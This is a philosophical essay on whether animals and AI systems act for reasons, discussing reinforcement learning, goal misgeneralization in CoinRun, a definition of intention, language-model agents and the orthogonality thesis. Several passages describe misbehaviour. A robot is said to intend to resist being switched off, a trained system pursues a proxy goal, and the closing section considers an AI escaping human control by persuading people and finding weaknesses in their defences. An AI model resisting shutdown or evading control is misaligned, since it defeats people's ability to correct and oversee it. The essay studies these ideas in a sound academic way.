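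Their objection applies to any experiment in which an animal learns that a source is unreliable by repeatedly being let down by it. One solution they suggest is to have the animal learn that Amy is unreliable by watching how others respond to her, without ever relying on her itself. *Are Humans the only Rational Animals?*, a handout for a talk by Melis, proposes also checking whether the animal hesitates as soon as it meets the unreliable source in a new setting. Niederl and Virányi accept that this immediate transfer matters, but do not think existing studies made the new setting different enough.

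Their second suggestion concerns reasons for action. An animal can reach food through either of two tunnels, one transparent and one opaque. Normally the difference should not matter to the animal, but if a competitor is watching, the animal has a reason to take the opaque tunnel. The experimenters would teach the animal about the food, the tunnels and the competitor separately, then see which tunnel it takes the first time it encounters all three together.

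Success would be impressive, because the animal could not have learned the right choice by trial and error. But it still might not show that the animal thinks about what favours what. The competitor's presence could simply make the animal want to stay out of sight, and it could choose the opaque tunnel for that purpose. Dancy would call the watching competitor an enabler, since it allows the tunnel's opacity to count in favour of taking the tunnel. A creature can respond correctly to an enabler without thinking of it as one. A heating system might stop using its thermometer whenever a window is open, and we would not say that it thinks about evidence. Success would therefore be much better evidence that the animal can pursue a goal flexibly than that it does the normative thinking Alvarez requires.

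### Two kinds of purposive action

Butterfill argues that there are two kinds of purposive action, and his distinction helps to show where these philosophers disagree. In unreflective purposive action, an agent acts in a way that is in fact sensible for achieving her purpose, whether or not she is aware of why it is sensible. When an agent acts for reasons in his sense, she does something partly because she sees considerations as justifying it.

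People can act for a reason, but they can also act purposively without being aware of one. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without considering whether she hopes to reach it in time or hopes the driver will notice her and wait. Her running has a purpose, but she may not be aware of either as her reason. Butterfill thinks that infants, dogs and rats act purposively only in this unreflective way.

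Butterfill connects the distinction with a dispute over what makes a consideration somebody's reason. Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Sarah may like lilies and also like being given flowers of any kind. On one theory, Ashwin's reason is whichever of these facts his action normally depends on for its success. On the other, it is whichever one he has in mind as justifying the purchase. Butterfill thinks the first theory fits unreflective action and the second fits action for reasons.

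Part of the disagreement about animals seems to be about what "acting for a reason" means. Glock distinguishes acting for reasons from reflecting on them, so he could accept much of what Butterfill says about the rat and still say that it presses the lever for a reason. Keil, Alvarez and Korsgaard reserve the phrase for something closer to Butterfill's more reflective kind of action.

Butterfill argues that awareness of reasons makes a difference to what people do, not just to how we describe it. He imagines Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, Ayesha, though he knows that bad driving will not impress her. Tom has a purpose, but he is acting irrationally by his own standards, and we cannot explain this by the conditions under which such driving normally succeeds. The rat that works for sugar it has turned against fails to get something it likes, but it does not ignore anything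 it recognises as a reason, because it has not yet discovered that it no longer likes sugar.

Butterfill's example shows that people can go wrong in a way that requires awareness of reasons, but it leaves open whether there is anything between this awareness and merely doing what works. A young child may drop one toy to pick up a better one, then put the new one down when she finds it is broken, long before she can think about whether anything justifies what she does. She treats some features of the toy as mattering, which is at least part of treating them as reasons.

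### Conditions that animals can meet

Animals clearly control their movements, and some also do one thing as a means to another. The best evidence of this comes from the devaluation experiments, in which rats worked less for a particular kind of food when it lost its value and stopped pressing when pressing no longer produced it. Their behaviour also depended on general features of the food, since a rat that had developed an aversion to sugar pressed less for sugar in general, not just for one particular pellet. But moths and matches also respond to general features without responding to reasons, so general responses alone do not show that the rats acted for reasons.

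There is some evidence that animals can fit what they do now to what they will want later. Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) kept western scrub-jays in two rooms on alternate mornings, one where they got breakfast and one where they did not. When the birds unexpectedly could store pine nuts in the evening, they hid far more in the room where they would otherwise have gone hungry. This is much simpler than a person rearranging a week to make time for swimming, but it connects a present activity to a future need.

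Whether animals see something good in what they pursue is harder to establish. A rat that has developed an aversion to sugar has to taste it again before the aversion affects how much it presses a lever to get it, which suggests that its pursuit depends partly on how it has experienced the food. This may be what Smithies and Weiss had in mind when they allowed that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it has no concept of value. However, determined pursuit doesn't establish that an animal likes what it is after, since some rats climbed a barrier to reach a painful rod.

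Animals without language cannot say why they act, but acting for a reason may not require this. The human cases suggest that people can respond to reasons they cannot state, and that the reasons they give may not be the ones that moved them. So it is reasonable to say that rats and chimpanzees sometimes act for reasons in Glock's and Hurley's undemanding sense. The existing experiments do not establish that these animals treat anything as counting in favour of what they do, since they could have passed by learning what leads to what and how much they want the results.

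## What it would take for an AI system to act for reasons

Psychologists use devaluation tests to find out whether a rat presses a lever for the food or merely out of habit. Engineers have built artificial systems that work in each of these ways, and they can often tell in advance which way a system will work because they choose how it learns and what it stores.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called a state, and produces an action. The action affects the next state, and the system receives a numerical reward. It gradually changes how it responds to each state to collect as much reward as it can over the whole task, not only at the next step. In 2015 a system of this kind learned to play Atari video games as well as people do, using only the picture on the screen and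 the score.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems that learn from reward are agents in a minimal sense. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, on which a creature acts when a state inside it leads to behaviour because the creature has learned to use that state as a sign of something in its surroundings. For example, a bird may learn to peck whenever its visual system responds to red pellets. Butlin thinks this theory is too broad, because it would count AlexNet as an agent. AlexNet is a program from 2012 that learned to label photographs by guessing and then receiving the correct label. Its guesses had no effect on which photograph came next, so it could not learn to do one thing in order to make another possible. A system that learns from reward often has to learn this, because the largest rewards may be several steps away.

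One common method, Q-learning, stores a value for every action in every state. The value is an estimate of how much reward will follow in total. After each action, the system calculates an error,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and adjusts the stored value to reduce it. R is the reward that has just arrived, Q(s, a) is the stored value of the action just taken, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the next state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for slightly less.

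Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction. If it turns right, it gets a reward of 1 and the trip ends. If it turns left, it gets no reward at first but enters a corridor, where going forward leads to a parcel and a reward of 10. All stored values start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half of the error.

1. On its first trip to the left, the turn produces no error, because nothing in the corridor has a value yet. Going forward produces an error of 10, so the value of going forward rises to 5.
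2. On its second trip, the turn leads to a state where the best action is worth 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of turning left rises to 2.25.
3. Turning right can never be worth more than 1, so from now on the robot will normally turn left.

After many trips, the values settle at 10 for going forward and 9 for turning left. The robot turns left because doing so has led to parcels, but it has stored only a number for each action and nothing about parcels.

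### When the parcel becomes worthless

Another robot might store a map of which actions lead where and, separately, how much each outcome is worth. At the junction, it would search ahead through the map and choose the route with the best result. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which search ahead in this way are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

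The two robots behave alike until parcels lose their value. Suppose each robot then collects a parcel at its charging station and gets no reward. The planner lowers the value it has stored for parcels. The next time it reaches the junction, it works out that turning left would only get it a parcel, and it turns right. The other robot has learned something about what to do at the charging station, but its stored value for turning left is still 9. With the numbers above, it makes six wasted trips before that value falls below 1. It resembles the rats that had earned 500 pellets and went on pressing, while the planner resembles the rats with less practice.

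Butlin argues that planners represent and act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals" (quoted in Dung, *Understanding Artificial Agency*). The fact that the parcel is on the left plays much the same part for the planner as the fact that there is flour in the jar plays for the baker. If someone moves the parcel, the planner takes another route.

But a lot depends on the words "given their goals". A planner built to assign a high value to radios being on would find its way to them as cleverly as Radio Man does. A radio's position would then count in favour of a route only in the sense that the route leads to what the planner pursues. Dung has a different objection, which is that the human brain also predicts the results of small movements, in ways that people can neither notice nor reflect on, and we would not normally call those predictions a person's reasons.

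### The coin or the end of the level

Even when a system is plainly pursuing something, its success may not show what that is. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The system got a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin, and it became good at the game. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the character generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, still avoiding the monsters.

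A character that keeps running to the right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a system in *CoinRun* in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that just kept moving or jumping to the right got it in 55.50%. Someone who knew only the system's score might conclude that it was trying to get the coin and often failing.

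The system may not have been pursuing the end of the level either. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the character ran through it all 114 times that it got there. One part of the system chose actions, and another estimated how much reward was still to come. The estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. The researchers had rewarded the system for getting the coin, but the part that estimated reward gave the highest value to being at the wall, and the part that chose actions kept moving the character right. It is not clear that any of these was *the* goal of the system as a whole.

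More varied training separates such features. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the system much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make a system pursue them anywhere. Holding up a second blue jar similarly tests whether the color mattered, but varied training also changes which features the system responds to.

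Langosco and colleagues also trained a system to open chests with keys, rewarding it only for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were now useless. The system had begun collecting keys as a means to opening chests, but it kept collecting them when extra keys no longer helped. People do this too, for example when they keep saving money long after they have enough for everything they want.

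### If the outcome were going to happen anyway

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition of intention that could help to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. In its simplest form, it goes like this:

An agent intended to cause an outcome by doing A if another action, B, would have been at least as good for the agent had B also been certain to cause that outcome.

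They give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and, as he knows he will, destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to him, losing the garage costs him 4, and he does not care about the car. We can compare his options when different outcomes are certain to happen whatever he does:

| What is certain to happen | Value of burning the garage | Value of leaving it alone |
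|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
| Bob gets the payout | 6 | 10 |
| Alice loses her car | 6 | 0 |

Bob intended to get the payout, because if he were going to get it anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone. He did not intend to destroy Alice's car, because if she were going to lose it anyway, he would still do better to burn the garage. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only outcomes the agent aims at. It leaves out side effects the agent merely foresees, such as the deaths of Ignatius's passengers, which Raz counted as intentional killings.

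Sometimes no single outcome is enough to explain an action. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and she would keep the money if she could get only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes such that, if they were all going to happen anyway, keeping the money would be just as good as giving it. The set includes all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

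The definition also covers the means to a goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, to work the machine, and to resist if someone tries to switch it off too soon. If any of these steps were going to happen without the robot's effort, the robot could skip it.

To apply the definition directly, we need to know what the agent believes and how much it values each outcome. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, which tests whether the agent acts differently when an outcome is already certain. When researchers put the coin right in front of the CoinRun character, the original system still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its whole aim. A system trained with coins in many places no longer headed for the end.

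Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and it began hinting at a yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple. In another case, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or may have led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm. It is hard to change one outcome in a prompt without changing other things that affect the answer.

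The behavioural version applies to anything that adapts to such changes, so it arguably applies to a working thermostat, which stops heating a room that is already warm. Ward and colleagues think the label is more appropriate the better we can understand a system as a rational agent. But even a thoroughly rational pursuit could pass the test and still be pointless. Radio Man would stay in his chair if every radio were going to come on by itself, so by this test he intends to turn the radios on.

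### Five dimensions of agency

Dung thinks it is a mistake to ask simply whether a system is an agent. He proposes five dimensions on which systems can differ:

- **Goal-directedness.** The system keeps seeking certain outcomes in varied circumstances. A chess program does this to some extent, and a system that calculates the value of outcomes before acting does it to a higher degree.
- **Autonomy.** It can start acting without a prompt, and relies on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
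- **Efficacy.** It can affect the world without somebody else carrying out its decisions.
- **Planning.** It can make decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- **Intentionality.** It can act for reasons.

A system can score highly on one dimension and poorly on another. For example, a person who is paralysed except for her eyes has little efficacy in Dung's sense, but may plan and act for reasons as well as anyone.

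On the fifth dimension, Dung suggests that two conditions are together sufficient. The first is that the system has beliefs, which means roughly that it can combine information in new ways, use it to pursue different goals and revise it in light of evidence. The second is that it can represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether both are necessary. That seems wise, because Huckleberry Finn seems to have protected Jim for a reason he never endorsed. Dung also suggests, more tentatively, that his account may help us think about whether agency contributes to a being's moral status.

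Dung's scheme is useful because AI has progressed unevenly across these dimensions. He rated language models low on efficacy because they only produced text, and low on autonomy because they ran only when prompted. Engineers have since changed much of this without necessarily affecting whether the models act for reasons.

### Agents built from language models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces systems that combine a language model with the ability to act in the world. The model writes a command, such as a database search. Another program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the task is done, which may take hours. By late 2026, people routinely give such agents long jobs, such as writing, testing and correcting a program.

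Suppose the baker opens a shop and asks an agent to order flour for the week. The agent checks the stock and finds that she will run out on Thursday. The cheapest supplier cannot deliver until Friday, so it orders from another one. If she asks why it did not choose the cheapest, it says that the flour would have arrived too late. If the cheapest supplier then offers to deliver on Wednesday, the agent switches the order to that supplier.

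The agent seems to do much of what the baker does when she fetches flour. It treats a general feature, the delivery date, consistently and fits the order into a wider aim. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that if people produced text like that of language models, we would assume they wanted to give a helpful answer and believed their words expressed one. We would take them to be acting for a reason, and Frankish asks whether we should say the same of the models.

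The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that this kind of everyday description is strong evidence. They argue that we reliably recognise that a model has answered a question, and that answering a question makes sense only as part of a network of beliefs and intentions, so we are also justified in attributing those to the model (as explained in Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The argument works only if answering, in the sense in which models plainly do it, requires such a network. A recorded timetable service can answer a caller's question about trains, but nobody infers from this that it intends to help.

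Models' explanations of what they do are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a model can produce a fitting reason for a choice it made for no reason. The reasoning that some models write out before they answer has a similar problem. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the validity of this reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right, and that some models even do better after training on nonsensical reasoning. The agent may have written that Friday was too late without this influencing the order, but we can investigate whether it did, for instance by changing the delivery dates.

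### Whether sampling can be choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not guided by reasons at all. His main conclusion is about moral responsibility, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does is morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
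3. Language models have neither of these.
4. So language models are not morally responsible for what they produce. The people and institutions that design and use them are.

To illustrate the second step, Keshet contrasts a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one with a thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room. The person is mistaken, but the thermometer has merely malfunctioned, because its reading means something only to the people who use it.

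Keshet defends the third step partly by describing how models produce text. At each point, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program then usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, so the same question may get different answers. Keshet says this randomness does not make the model the author of what it writes, though it may look like a choice between alternatives. He thinks the same is true of models that write out several lines of reasoning and select one, because they select by likelihood, consistency or some score. A model may also say that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and defend breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding.

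Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but this does not show that models never choose. If an engineer removes the randomness by always taking the most probable token, it is still just as unclear whether the model acts for reasons. The answer must depend on how the model arrives at the probabilities. If the flour agent gives a high probability to the second supplier's name because Friday is too late, the random step is only a small part of why it names that supplier.

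Keshet would say that calculating probabilities is itself only a matter of statistical patterns. Millière and Buckner warn against assuming that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Training rewards a result, and a model may learn sophisticated ways to achieve it. For example, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered the representation of one square, the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board. This does not prove that the representation meant anything to the model in Keshet's sense, but it shows that "statistical patterns" can include an internal representation that guides the model's moves.

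His point about promises is stronger. People also contradict themselves, but someone who notices a contradiction is under some pressure to give up one of the claims. A model often corrects itself when a user points out an inconsistency, but if it says the opposite in the next conversation, it is hard to see the correction as a commitment. This difficulty would be less serious for an agent that keeps records and acts on them for weeks. Acting for a reason may also not require commitment, since a small child can pick up a toy for a reason without being morally responsible for anything.

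### Free will and responsiveness to reasons

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) sets less demanding conditions. List holds that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and controls what it does through its own beliefs and goals. He does not claim that any current system meets all three conditions. He suggests testing a system by asking whether we need to describe it in this way to explain what it does. Unlike Dennett, he treats a good explanation of this kind as evidence that the system really is an agent, not as what makes it one.

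On List's account, when he raises his arm to vote, his intention controls the movement if he would not have raised his arm without the intention, and would still have raised it with the intention in slightly different circumstances. Similarly, suppose the flour agent represents the delivery as too late. If it would have ordered from the cheapest supplier without this representation, and would still have avoided that supplier if the email had used different words, we explain more by citing the representation than by listing the billions of calculations that produced the order.

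This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a system can't act for reasons if it can be described in terms of calculations. The baker's brain cells can also be described without mentioning flour, and the baker still acts for reasons. But List's conditions are not meant to separate reasons from attraction. Radio Man seems to meet them, unless his disposition is a compulsion. He has beliefs about where the radios are, he could stay in his chair, and what he is after controls where he goes.

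In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) borrows a standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their account, an agent is weakly responsive to reasons if there is at least one possible situation in which it would recognise a sufficient reason to do something else, and do it. Sekatskaya thinks current language models arguably show some responsiveness of this kind. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. If a friend asks what you think of his mediocre novel, you cannot be both perfectly frank and perfectly kind, and there is no exact rule for how to compromise. A model in the same position has to work out what the user wants and how much each consideration matters in the circumstances.

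She then asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons could not respond to its own. Her argument has a gap, because a confidence trickster may understand his victim's reasons well and use them to predict what she will do, without regarding them as reasons for him to do anything. The flour agent may likewise track what counts in favour of an order from the baker's point of view. To have a reason of its own, it would also have to treat her needs as counting in favour of what it does. An employee who orders the flour usually does this, even if she cares nothing about bread, because she sees a point in doing her job.

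According to Millière and Buckner, Butlin has more recently argued that many agents built from language models are sensitive to how their outputs help them reach a goal, but that most do not have desires in a fuller sense, because their designers give them their goals and they do not develop a coherent set of goals through learning. Whether an agent's goals are coherent seems to matter more than where they came from. The employee also got her task from someone else, and nobody chooses to be hungry. But she can weigh the order against her other aims, and refuse if her employer asks her to steal the flour. An agent that refuses because of its training may be weighing its aims in a similar way, or may just have a second disposition that is stronger than the first. The same doubt arose about Radio Man when he avoided radios wired to explosives.

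### Representations that work like intentions

In "Intention-like representations in language models?", the philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether models have internal states that resemble intentions, as distinct from beliefs. The features that matter include a directive function and a role in planning, according to AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*.

An example from Anscombe illustrates the idea of a directive function. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man has butter on his list and buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, whereas if the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. The shopper's list directs what happens, as an intention does, and the detective's list records it, as a belief does.

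Language models have states that seem to direct what they write. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, a line ending in "grab it". They found that activity inside the model represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, and the line it wrote ended with that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

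The two kinds of list are unusually hard to tell apart in a language model. Developers first train it to predict text, so the activity for "rabbit" could be a forecast of how the line will end. But the model also writes the line, so the forecast helps to make itself true. We could test this by disrupting the line halfway through, so that "rabbit" no longer follows naturally. If the activity works like a forecast, the model should drop "rabbit" and predict a different ending. If it works like an intention, the model should try to reach "rabbit" another way. G. and Lindsey's finding that a model can compare its words with a stored plan fits the second possibility, though it concerned how the model judged its own words, not how it steered them.

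Williams's approach could establish that something in the model functions as an aim. That would be progress, because it was unclear whether anything in the CoinRun system did. But finding an intention would not settle whether the model had a reason for it.

### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. On this view, an AI system could be far more intelligent than any human and have as its only final goal making as many paperclips as possible, or counting the grains of sand on a beach.

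The guise of the good might seem to rule this out:

1. Whoever acts for a reason sees something good in what she does.
2. There is nothing good about making endless paperclips for their own sake.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent would not be wrong about this.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent system that acted for reasons would not make endless paperclips for their own sake.

Bostrom can reject the third step. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and someone with this skill may be quite wrong about what is worth having. He points out that Parfit's man, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, could be excellent at getting what he wants even if he is irrational.

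The third step is more plausible if seeing something good in an action means believing that it is good, as Raz holds. Beliefs respond to evidence, and a more intelligent agent is usually better at noticing when the evidence is against a belief. If the system made paperclips only because it believed they were good, and there were evidence that they were not, it might well work this out and stop. This would limit which goals a very intelligent agent could keep. But designers don't have to build a system this way. The delivery robot that planned its route changed the value it gave parcels when they stopped bringing rewards, but no argument that parcels were worthless would have changed that value.

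The conclusion also applies only to systems that act for reasons in pursuing their final goals. An AI that makes paperclips could be like the man who counts grass and gets nothing from it. It would have a reason to buy wire, because wire can be made into paperclips, but it would see nothing good in paperclips themselves. According to the guise of the good, it would not be making paperclips for a reason, though the effect on people who needed the wire for something else would be just as bad.

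A common argument that AI threatens human survival combines Bostrom's thesis with the claim that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. In "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the two claims rely on different ideas of intelligence. Instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a goal, can go with any goal. But to outdo people at everything, a system would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on whether goals are worth pursuing. The conclusion does not follow if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and if the meaning stays the same, they think at least one premise is false.

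A defender of the argument could say that a system might reflect on its goal and keep it. If asked whether to stop making paperclips, it might answer that stopping would lead to fewer paperclips. Müller and Cannon could fairly object that the system is using its goal to judge that same goal. A person who wonders whether her career is worth pursuing does not settle the question by noting that giving it up would be bad for her career.

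But a system probably would not need this kind of reflection to escape control. It would need to predict what people will do, persuade them, and find weaknesses in their defences, which are all skills at finding means. If asked, it might even be able to write an excellent essay on why paperclips are not worth making, and then go back to making them. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. Their objection brings out an ambiguity in the argument, but a system that never evaluated whether its goal was worth pursuing could still be very hard to stop.
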